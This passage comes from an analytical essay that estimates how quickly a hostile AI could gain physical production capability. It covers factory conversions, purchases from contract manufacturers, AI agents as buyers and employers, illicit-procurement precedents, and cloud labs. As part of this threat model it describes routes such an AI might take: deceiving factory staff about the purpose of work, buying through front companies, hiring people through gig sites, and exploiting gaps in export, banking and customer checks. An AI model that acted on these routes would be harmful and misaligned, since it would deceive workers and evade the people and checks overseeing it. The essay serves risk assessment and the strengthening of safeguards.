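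Getting from the first bomber to peak output thus took about as long as building and equipping the factory, or somewhat longer. One reason was that Ford made hard steel dies, as it did for cars, which last for very long runs but take a long time to make and alter. The Army kept asking for changes as reports came back from combat, and a change could turn a finished die into scrap. Ford and the Army eventually batched the changes and left many to separate modification centres so that the main line could keep moving. Another reason was that there was little housing near the plant, and for a time workers left almost as fast as Ford could hire them.

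The ventilator conversions of 2020 went much faster. Before the pandemic, Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, made at most a couple of hundred ventilators a month. Ventec and General Motors announced a partnership on 20 March. GM prepared space in an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and the first ventilators left for hospitals on 17 April. By the start of September the two companies had delivered all 30,000 ventilators the US government had ordered.

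Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a simpler ventilator that runs on air pressure instead of electricity. Airon, the Florida company that designed it, had been making about three a day. On 30 March Ford announced that it would start production within about three weeks at a components plant in Michigan and make 50,000 by early July. It finished the 50,000 at the end of August, roughly eight weeks late.

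Both projects skipped the slowest stages. The ventilators were existing products that hospitals already used, and American regulators had relaxed their rules for the emergency. Workers assembled the machines largely by hand at workstations, so nobody had to wait for presses or remove a car line. The carmakers added floor space, staff, and purchasing departments that could quickly find large numbers of unfamiliar parts. The conversions show how fast a big manufacturer can start assembling a small, proven product, but they offer little evidence about turning car-making machinery to another use, because the carmakers hardly used any.

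### Comparing the cases

The times below start from different events, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Case | Clock starts | Time to first unit | Time to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Ventec ventilators, 2020 | Partnership announced | 4 weeks | 30,000 made in just over 5 months |
| Ford and GE ventilators, 2020 | Plan announced | About 3 weeks planned | 50,000 made in 5 months |
| Tesla Fremont, cars to robots, 2026 | Last Model S and X | 5½ months to announced production | At least 17 months, on Musk's forecast |
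| Tesla Shanghai, new factory, 2019 | Groundbreaking | 8 months to trial cars | About a year |
| Ford Willow Run, new factory, 1941–44 | Groundbreaking | 17 months | About 3 years to peak |
| US car plant retool (Denain and Rivière) | Start of retool | 6–10 months | No estimate |
| New factory in China (Denain and Rivière) | Start of construction | 6–9 months at best | No estimate |
| New factory in most Western countries (Denain and Rivière) | Start of construction | 2 years or more | No estimate |

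Tesla's projects in Shanghai and Fremont make the most useful comparison, since the same company ran both in a hurry. The Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, as Denain and Rivière note. By January 2020, about a year after groundbreaking, Tesla announced that the plant had shown it could build more than 3,000 cars a week. The plant could copy a working process because Tesla had already been building the same car, the Model 3, in California for more than two years. In Fremont, Tesla had a building, a workforce and years of experience there, but the product was new, and the company expects the production ramp-up alone to take longer than the whole Shanghai project.

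Musk's rule is that a production ramp is as difficult as the parts are new. Willow Run suggests that new methods and inexperienced workers also make a ramp difficult. The B-24 was an existing design, and Ford had access to Consolidated's drawings and its San Diego plant. But Ford was building the bomber in a new way, with new tools and people who had never built aircraft, and the ramp was still long. A hostile AI that stole a complete set of drawings would be in a similar position, because drawings contain little of the tacit knowledge that makes a process work.

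A factory can also run far below its planned rate for a long time. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility, an American robot maker, produces 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its RoboFab factory, against a stated target of 10,000. Low demand may explain much of that shortfall, since few customers have productive work for humanoids yet. Whatever the cause, a factory's announced capacity is a poor guide to how much it could produce next month.

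How much the ramp matters depends on how many units someone needs. Goods come out during a ramp, just slowly. At 500 robots a week, Tesla could make 5,000 in ten weeks, long before it got near its planned rate. A plan that needed a few thousand of something would face a delay closer to the "first unit" column of the table, while one that needed millions would have to wait for the last column. (What 5,000 of today's robots could accomplish is a separate matter.)

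### What better planning could shorten

None of these cases measures what a very capable AI could do. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and don't try to model a superintelligent AI in charge. Tesla had the AI tools of 2026 available and still expects its production ramp to take a year or more. This is some evidence that today's tools don't eliminate slow ramps, though nobody outside the company knows how much it relied on them.

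The time spent on design and planning could shrink by the largest percentage. Many copies of an AI could check thousands of drawings at once, look for parts that will be hard to make, and order equipment with long delivery times on the first day. They could also simulate the new production line before its equipment arrived, so technicians would find fewer robots in each other's way. This would help most where a company starts without a finished design. It would have helped GM much less, because Ventec had already designed the product.

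Shortening the ramp to full production would save more time than shortening the work before it. On Musk's forecast, Fremont takes five and a half months to reach production and at least twelve more to reach the full rate. Halving the ramp would save at least six months, compared with less than three for halving the time to first production. Much of the work in a ramp is diagnosis, such as finding out why one gear in fifty is noisy or why a panel fits on some days and not others. Human teams can investigate only a limited number of faults at a time. An AI could work on all of them in parallel, provided the line had enough sensors or enough people willing to inspect it.

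After each diagnosis, somebody still has to correct the tool and test new samples. Better diagnosis means fewer of these rounds, but it doesn't shorten the cutting, shipping and testing in each one.

Machine delivery would be hard to speed up. The maker of a large press has to cast and machine its frame, then move many tonnes of steel by ship or lorry. A buyer with enough money may save months by jumping the queue or finding a second-hand press, but if several buyers do this at once, somebody else waits longer. Concrete foundations also take time. Engineers normally rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, although some mixes harden faster and builders can put lighter equipment on it sooner.

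Endurance testing is even harder to speed up. Suppose a robot hand has to last for a year of eight-hour days, or about 2,900 hours. A test rig running nonstop takes four months to reach that total. Engineers can test a hundred hands side by side to see how much they vary, but the test still takes four months. They can raise the load to wear the hands out sooner, but this risks causing failures that would never occur in normal use or missing some that would. An AI that could predict a year's wear from a week's test would save most of this time, but to predict reliably it would probably need data from many similar hands that had already worn out, which wouldn't exist for a new design.

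Excellent planning could plausibly take months off a conversion like Fremont's, and perhaps halve the total time. The cases don't support cutting it to days, except where the plant already has suitable machines and the product is already being made elsewhere.

### Converting a plant without the owner's help

These times are a benchmark for a hostile AI, though it could be faster. Companies care about cost, safety law and their reputation, and they avoid paying for speed they don't need. A hostile AI might care about none of this. It might accept products too poor for a company to sell, such as a robot that wore out in a month, if a month was all it needed. Much of Tesla's remaining work on durability would then be unnecessary.

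Such shortcuts suit one-off supply better than sustained production, because low-quality products that fail early need repairs and replacements. Skipping part approval can also slow a line down, because bad parts jam machines and stop assembly. Tesla's misaligned parts, for example, caused problems in the factory before any customer had seen a robot.

The need for secrecy would be a much bigger handicap. The Fremont conversion involved weeks of demolition with heavy machinery, new concrete, truckloads of equipment, and staff transferred from other lines, including dozens from the Model Y. Lambert and other reporters followed it from outside. As with a hacked plant, an AI would have to deceive the staff about the purpose of the work. If they believed it, suppliers and permit offices could cooperate as usual. The conversion would then take about as long as an ordinary one, and the AI would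 have to keep up the deception for six months or more.

An AI that seized factories openly would lose that cooperation altogether. The nearest historical comparison is probably the Soviet Union in 1941, which moved more than 1,500 large factories east as the German army advanced and had many of them producing again within months. That was very fast for an industry under attack, but the factories took their machines and many of their workers with them, mostly went back to making products they knew, and were moved by a government with almost unlimited power over labour and railways. An AI that had seized a plant against resistance would also be under attack, but would have no such government to help it.

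## Buying from contract manufacturers and hiring people

An AI with money might never need to seize or convert a factory. Companies all over the world already have machines, staff and permits, and they make things for paying customers. Apple, for example, sells more than 200 million iPhones a year and leaves nearly all the assembly to contract manufacturers such as Foxconn. A hostile AI could do the same by sending drawings and payments to manufacturers, whose staff would make the products thinking they had an ordinary customer.

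Buying avoids most of the difficulties of seizing factories, because the workforce cooperates and the supplier handles the retooling. But this works only if the AI has money and a person or company to spend it through, it can manage suppliers competently, and nobody along the way refuses the order.

### From a drawing to a delivery

A company without a factory that wants a kettle made sends the drawings, parts list and quantity to several manufacturers and asks for quotes. Some websites calculate a price for a simple metal bracket within seconds of receiving the file. A quote for a whole kettle usually takes a week or more, because estimators have to price every part.

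The manufacturer's engineers then review the design for features they can't make cheaply or reliably, such as a wall too thin for the plastic to fill. Once both sides agree on changes, the manufacturer orders the tooling, which the customer normally pays for. Volume production starts after the customer approves the first samples and, usually, pays a deposit.

The times below are typical ones for a customer with finished drawings. They vary with size, complexity and the season.

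| Order | First pieces | Volume delivery | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare circuit boards | 1–5 working days | 2–4 weeks | Unusual materials or many layers |
| Assembled circuit boards | 1–3 weeks | 4–16 weeks | Chips and connectors out of stock |
| Machined metal parts | A few days to 3 weeks | 3–8 weeks | Tight tolerances, surface treatment |
| Moulded plastic parts | 2–12 weeks, mostly for the mould | 2–4 weeks after approval | Corrections to the mould |
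| Complete new product | 2–4 months | 6–12 months | The slowest part, safety certification |
| Existing product, new label | Days | 3–8 weeks | Minimum order, shipping |

Sea freight from China to Europe or the American east coast adds four to six weeks, and air freight adds about one week. If a buyer can use something already in a warehouse, the delays in the table don't apply and the only wait is for delivery.

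Manufacturers look more closely at complex orders. When a customer orders a simple part through a quoting website, the first person to study its shape may be the machinist who cuts it, and a machinist who sees one bracket seldom knows what product it belongs to. For a complete product, engineers spend weeks with the drawings, the finance department checks the customer's credit, and managers negotiate a contract, often after meeting the customer. Most of these people want to know whether they can make the product and whether the customer will pay. They learn a lot about its purpose along the way, but it isn't usually their job to investigate it.

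### AI designs that people have built

The table leaves out design, which AI has already shortened. In December 2025 VentureBeat reported that an AI from the startup Quilter had laid out the circuit boards for a small Linux computer. Starting from a chipmaker's reference design, it placed 843 components and routed the copper tracks between them. The AI learned by trial and error against the physical constraints on a circuit, and is not a language model. Human engineers spent 38.5 hours on setup and clean-up, whereas professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the whole job.

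Sierra Circuits, a contract manufacturer in California, made the boards, and the computer started on the first attempt. By Quilter's own figures, only about one in ten boards work in their first version. Going from circuit diagram to finished boards took one week instead of the typical 11. This is weaker evidence about production in large numbers, because Quilter said it still had to test long-run reliability and variation across larger batches, among other things.

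General-purpose models can design mechanical things too. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents running models from Anthropic and OpenAI designed every robot in the study. The researchers built and tested the robots and judged from videos whether each worked. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that improved a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, by adjusting about 1,650 dimensions. It improved the design's score by a third with only fifteen simulations and $19 of model calls. The gain held up in a more detailed simulation, but that is not a physical test. The agent could begin only once the stent's shape existed as a set of adjustable numbers.

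Circuit boards benefit more than most products from faster design, because they need no moulds and a specialist shop can make them in days. Making a kettle would still take longer, because its steel mould has to be made first.

### AI agents as buyers

The longest-running public test of an AI buyer is a shop in Anthropic's offices, which the company runs with Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but lost money, partly because it gave away goods and discounts. The second phase used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent then sourced goods reliably and priced them at a profit, and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The shop expanded to New York and London.

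A second agent ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls to customers' specifications, which is the closest the project came to contract manufacturing. One of the most helpful changes was requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before promising anything. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic. The agent never had access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

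Its judgement remained poor in unfamiliar situations. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Andon Labs had seen similar weaknesses elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human intervention.

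In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the job of opening a shop in San Francisco. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. The shop was ready on opening day, but Luna had forgotten to schedule any staff, SFist (2026) reported. It also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September Luna had $60,000 left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

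Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays stranger purchases by the agent running Andon Labs' café, including 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The suppliers presumably delivered what it ordered, but the agent had misjudged what the café could use. A buyer of custom parts can make the same kind of mistake, because a part can match its drawing and still not fit the product. Factories send samples to catch this, but somebody has to pick up the sample and try it.

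A hostile AI with enough money could tolerate waste, so the trials should be judged by whether the goods arrived, not by profit. On that measure they went fairly well. The San Francisco shop opened for under $100,000, and the office shop learned to get most of what its customers wanted. The models were also weaker than the best now available. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't Anthropic's strongest model even when the San Francisco shop opened. The office shopkeeper had to deal with Anthropic staff trying to trick it. A current model would probably buy better, but no public trial has had one manage a tooling order or a production contract from start to finish.

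AI agents can also make deals without a human approving each one. In another experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic had copies of Claude trade employees' belongings with one another, and they settled every sale without consulting the owners. However, a factory's sales manager would ask harder questions than a copy of Claude trading second-hand goods.

### AI agents as employers

Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they weren't relying on an AI to honour a contract.

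Managing people went less smoothly than hiring them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. One founder said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

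A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because following them would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager. Such mistakes do no harm in a shop, but a workshop with an equally confused manager would depend on its staff to notice bad instructions. Staff who understand the work well enough to do that may also start to wonder what it is for.

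An AI can now hire people for short tasks through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets software post jobs and pay people to do them. By July the site said that more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Registrations overstate how much work gets done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on one day in February. Requesters had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker as hired.

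About a third of the listings came through software channels, although a person may have been behind many of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. People had submitted nearly 51,000 applications, so willing workers were easy to find. However, more than 90% of the jobs could be done remotely, and a typical job was following a social media account. The site shows that an AI could quickly get somebody to collect a parcel. Toolmakers and maintenance electricians would be harder to hire, because they already have jobs and need a workshop and weeks of steady employment to produce anything.

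### Forethought's tenfold estimate

A much more capable AI might get far more out of human workers. Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing workers, before robots replace them. In its scenario, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise each of them in real time, improve processes across whole factories and coordinate large projects.

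The estimate multiplies three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations, and 2 for extra manual workers, as people who lose desk jobs to AI move into physical work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

Forethought bases the first factor on studies of workers within the same firm, where the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. It assumes that good advice could close this gap. But some of the gap comes from strength, dexterity and long practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Machines also set the pace of many jobs. If a moulding machine makes one kettle body a minute, the worker unloading it can't unload two. Evidence from desk work suggests smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2023 that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 14% more problems an hour. Novices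 gained 34% and the most skilled hardly anything. That assistant was much weaker than today's AI, which could produce larger gains.

The factor of 3 for organisations looks high. It comes from comparing top firms with the average, and top firms often have newer machines as well as better managers. The economist Chad Syverson compared American plants within the same narrow industry and found that one at the 90th percentile gets about twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If the spread is roughly even on both sides, an average plant would gain only about 40% by catching up with the 90th percentile. In an experiment in India, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave textile plants months of free management consulting, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. An AI would presumably do better than the consultants because it could stay permanently.

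Extra workers help only if they have equipment, space and materials. Some factories stand idle at night and could add shifts, but steelworks and chip plants already run around the clock. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for 60% of output, doubling the workforce without adding equipment raises output by about half (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). New workers would also need training, and it might take years for that many people to change occupation.

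More cautious factors of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 multiply to about 2.7. These factors are only illustrative, and a very capable AI could well exceed them, but the estimate is sensitive to the factors chosen. Cutting each of Forethought's own factors by a quarter lowers the total from 12 to 5. Materials could limit output further, since ten times as many kettles need ten times as much steel. Mines and power stations would also have to grow, and their output depends more on equipment than on how well people work.

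The estimate also describes a whole economy that has accepted AI management. A hostile AI secretly running one company could benefit from at most the first two factors, and only inside that company. For such an AI, I think a figure closer to two than ten is more reasonable on present evidence.

### What illicit buyers have obtained

The nearest precedents for a customer with something to hide are people who bought for weapons programmes and sanctioned states. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, headed a network that sold enrichment technology from about 1987 to 2003 to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Dozens of people and companies in more than a dozen countries took part.

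Libya wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian contract manufacturer, supplied some of the parts under an order worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million at the time). The company, which said it did not know what the parts were for, shipped four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. By then Western intelligence services had been watching the network supplying Libya for years. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying Scomi's parts diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its programme that December. After six years and payments usually estimated at around $100 million, Libya had many parts but no working plant.

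Iran got further but took longer. It received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in the late 1980s and began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006. Diplomacy accounts for some of that time. But even with the drawings and parts it had bought, Iran still had to learn how to make the centrifuges and keep them running.

Buyers of standard goods have moved much faster. In 2023 American prosecutors charged three people over two small Brooklyn companies that had sent about 300 shipments of electronics, worth some $7 million, to Russia in roughly a year. Some of the same components were found in captured Russian equipment in Ukraine. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's AI chips within about eight months. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

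Court cases cover only the schemes that were caught, so they make exposure look more certain than it is. Trade figures help to correct for this. The KSE Institute in Kyiv estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the full-scale invasion. But Russia is a large country with banks, customs officers and friendly neighbours. An AI without a state's support is more like the Brooklyn group, which obtained millions of dollars' worth of catalogue parts before the arrests.

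Neither Scomi's review of its order nor its inspection of the parts stopped the Libyan deal. Intelligence work did, years after the first sale.

### Checks on customers, exports and payments

Most checks are meant to stop weapons programmes, criminals and sanctioned states, and hardly any of them test whether the customer is an AI. The most general obstacle is that an AI can't legally open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name, so a person or company has to do it, as Andon Labs did for Luna. Banks must then identify the account holder and report suspicious payments, but they often can't tell who really owns or controls a company. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that only about one country in ten was effective at preventing the misuse of companies.

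Manufacturers commonly check a new customer's credit and look for the name on sanctions lists. For most ordinary goods, they generally don't have to find out what a domestic customer will do with the product. Governments scrutinize exports of sensitive goods more closely. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, including the most precise machine tools. The exporter needs a licence, and officials can ask who will use the machine and for what.

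These controls have well-known gaps. They apply when goods cross a border, but generally not to sales within a country. China, the world's largest producer of machine tools, is outside the arrangement, while Russia is a member and can block changes because members decide by consensus. Enforcement is also thin, with only about a dozen US export control officers stationed abroad in 2024. The controls are strictest for rare, highly capable equipment, and the ordinary motors, circuit boards and steel brackets that make up most of a robot or a workshop usually need no licence.

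Some gaps in safeguards look easy to narrow. Mehta and Deshkumar found no working screen for abusive jobs on RentAHuman, and workers there had no reliable way to know whether software had posted a job. Seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. Cloud labs have their own screening, and the stakes there are higher.

### Which levels money can reach

Some people will do damage for pay. In March 2024 several men set fire to a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. Their ringleader had taken instructions online from Russia's Wagner group. Police arrested the first suspects within weeks. An AI could in principle hire people in the same way, with the same risk that they get caught and talk.

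Buying works best for one-off supply. An AI with a usable company and a bank account could get standard goods in days, simple custom parts in weeks and a batch of a new product in several months. What it could buy would depend on its budget and on how ordinary the goods looked.

A company can also sustain production by buying from contract manufacturers, as Apple does. Setting this up for a new product would normally take six months to a year, and no AI is publicly known to have done it. The arrangement would also be fragile, because suppliers need regular payment, somebody has to deal with faulty batches, and a frozen account or a police inquiry could stop deliveries within days. The longer the orders continued, the more people would have a chance to ask about them.

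Buying alone can't make an AI self-sufficient, because every order relies on human labour somewhere. An AI could buy robots, machine tools and generators in the hope of replacing that labour later, but it would have to keep buying spare parts from people until the machines could make their own.

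## Laboratories that run experiments by remote order

Cloud labs run experiments that customers specify over the internet. An AI with an account could use one much as a scientist does, since neither has to be in the room. These labs mostly send back information, sometimes with a small sample, so they don't replace a factory, but what they send could help an AI get things made elsewhere.

### From a request to a result

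*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how an order usually proceeds. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the lab's software. The materials may be samples the customer posts to the lab or common supplies the lab stocks. Software turns the plan into machine instructions, which the instruments carry out. Many labs show the data almost as it comes in, so the customer can adjust the experiment partway through. The customer then receives a full set of data, and in some cases the lab ships the products back.

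In Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory in Boston, for example, each cart holds one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robot arm that moves samples on and off it. A track carries the samples between carts in plastic plates, whose rows of tiny wells serve as test tubes. People prepare the liquids, load them along with clean plates and pipette tips, and remove everything afterwards. At Emerald Cloud Lab, whose remote service is older than Ginkgo's, technicians also perform parts of the experiments, according to IET's *Automated cloud lab will handle all aspects of daily lab work*.

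People also deal with whatever goes wrong. The A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, runs overnight without staff, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes students who get an alert, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. At first, the researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Most robots in such laboratories still can't detect and correct their own handling errors as they work, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026).

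### How many there are

Very few automated laboratories are open to outside customers. Most belong to a drug company or a university and serve its own researchers. Contract research firms have accepted outside work for decades, but they "still rely heavily on skilled human labor", according to Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*. An AI using such a firm would explain to people there what it wanted, as it would at a machine shop.

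Estimates of the number of cloud labs vary because people count different things. In April 2025, Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND listed 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide. The writer Rob Reid said on a podcast that there are "dozens, maybe a hundred". An essay from around March 2026, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, argues that only a handful sell access and that most of RAND's 15 are internal facilities. It names Emerald, Ginkgo and Strateos as the main ones.

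Even that list may be too long. Strateos began as Transcriptic, a start-up founded in 2012 that called itself the first robotic cloud lab, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). In April 2023 Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building private labs at its customers' sites. It also ran a remote-controlled laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. In 2024, four years after opening that laboratory, Lilly sold most of it to the contract research firm Arctoris, which moved the equipment to Oxford, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. Another firm, SpiroChem, bought the chemistry equipment, PharmiWeb (2024) reported.

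Other labs have opened or are planned. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built one on Emerald's system, with more than 200 instruments and a budget of $40 million, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023). Ginkgo opened its laboratory to online orders on 2 March 2026. The company is due to build a 97-robot laboratory in Washington State for the US Department of Energy by 2030, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

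Prices vary widely between labs. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, while Ginkgo's prices start at $39 a run. The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its AI shopkeeper would pay for over 2,500 of the cheapest runs at Ginkgo, but not for a year at Emerald. Getting started also takes work, because each lab has its own software and a new experiment may need several rounds of consultation before it runs properly. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian, who compares getting started to establishing "a client relationship" rather than opening an account.

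### Coscientist and the A-Lab

One of the two best-known early demonstrations, both from 2023, was Coscientist, built by Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web, read instrument manuals and write code for laboratory robots. Asked to carry out two chemical reactions, it worked out the procedure and ran a liquid-handling robot. When its code for a heating device failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended products. People carried the plates between machines but left the decisions to the AI. The reactions were already well known, so the achievement was connecting a language model to laboratory equipment.

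The A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the lab had tried to make 58 inorganic compounds that computer models predicted would be stable, and had succeeded with 41 in 17 days. The system chose recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The lab then identified the products from how they scattered X-rays, and tried a different recipe if the first one failed.

Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed this in a January 2024 paper, arguing that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They concluded that the automated analysis of its X-ray data was often wrong, and that about two thirds of its successes were probably already known compounds. In many of these compounds, different elements share positions in the crystal at random, whereas the predicted version has them in a regular order. The two can be hard to tell apart with X-rays.

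About two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded in *Author Correction* that readers could misinterpret its claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive.

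The critics were therefore largely right about novelty, but the claim that the lab could make most of its targets still held in a weaker form, with 36 of 57 made. For an AI that wants a particular material, being able to make it matters more than being the first to do so. But the dispute also shows a weakness in automated research, since people took two years to agree on what most of the samples were after the robots had made them in 17 days.

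### GPT-5's protein experiments

The largest published demonstration so far connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory. The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so instruments can measure the yield from its brightness. GPT-5 designed plates of different mixtures, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The partners repeated this six times.

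The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports 29,527 on 480 plates over the six rounds. A human team could hardly have tested even the smaller number by hand.

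It is less clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round. By then the team had given the model internet access, tools for data analysis and a paper describing the previous record, but Ginkgo's staff had also changed the DNA and improved the way they prepared the cell contents. Earlier, they had adjusted several stock solutions because results from identical mixtures varied too much. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture gave only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. OpenAI acknowledges that the work covered only one protein in one system and needed experienced people to handle reagents and change the protocol.

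The timing is more relevant to a takeover than the cost. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse each round and propose the next, so six rounds would need less than a day of the model's time, but the work took six months. Each reaction ran for about 20 hours, and the rest of the time presumably went on preparing materials, running up to 146 plates in a round, waiting for machines and improving the process. A model that thought ten times as fast would have saved only a few hours. A better model might still have saved months by needing fewer rounds, just as better diagnosis could shorten a factory's ramp-up.

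### The newest autonomous laboratories

Several groups have since handed more of the work to AI. According to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google described agents in October 2026 that design molecules, use a liquid-handling robot to run tests and revise their designs. The system keeps a digital model of the workbench, including the arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. It checks each plan against this model before anything moves, to prevent collisions and similar mistakes.

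In one of Google's tests, the agents found what looked like a better molecule for recognising myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. A control experiment showed that the molecule wasn't recognising its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. People took two years to sort out the same kind of error at the A-Lab, although Google's was much simpler. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

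NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory at the university that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people decide what it should investigate. In all of these cases, the AI works in a laboratory that people built for a particular kind of problem. None of them shows an AI arranging a new kind of experiment at a commercial lab without help from the staff.

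### Why a laboratory is a poor factory

A cloud lab is more flexible than a car assembly line, but its instruments limit what it can do. Emerald offers 190 capabilities, ranging from basic chemistry to cell biology, according to Technology Networks' *Building the World's First University Cloud Lab*. A customer can combine them in very many ways, but if a technique needs an instrument that the lab doesn't have, somebody must buy and install one. Brockmann and colleagues add that some laboratory tasks still have no suitable robot.

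Ginkgo's stock of materials similarly limited GPT-5. The model could choose only from a list of available ingredients and suggested more than 20 additions. Staff bought those they could find, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. Once it had more ingredients, GPT-5 put so many into some mixtures that the calculated amount of water was negative. The technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger volume. Their help made a faulty order usable, and it also meant that someone was looking at what the customer had ordered.

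Each of Ginkgo's reactions had a volume of only 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, so the 480 plates contained about three litres in total. Even at the best yields the researchers list for these plates, about 0.8 grams per litre, six months of work would have produced less than three grams of protein, which is ample for measuring a protein but far too little to supply a product.

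The knowledge a cloud lab produces can be copied freely and used elsewhere. The improved protein mixture is already on sale. An AI could in principle use a cloud lab to test a battery material or a coating, then order larger quantities from a chemical manufacturer. It would still have to wait for that company, and a recipe that works in a tiny well may not work in a tank. The tenfold difference between Ginkgo's plates and tubes came from the change of container alone, since both held 20 microlitres.

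On the four levels of physical capability, then, a cloud lab offers one-off supply of very small samples. It could support sustained production by improving a design, but it has no means of carrying it out. Like any other supplier that depends on human labour, it can't make an AI self-sufficient. (Some takeover scenarios use laboratory orders as a first step towards molecular nanotechnology, which would change this picture if it worked.)

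Laboratories also keep unusually good records. All processes at Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab are traceable from end to end, according to a job advertisement, Simplify's *Scientific Operations*. Google's system saves video of each run with a log of the robot's actions. Scientists want these records so they can repeat experiments, but they would also help an investigator. They would be less useful for stopping an order in progress unless a person or software was checking them at the time.

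### How serious the security risk is

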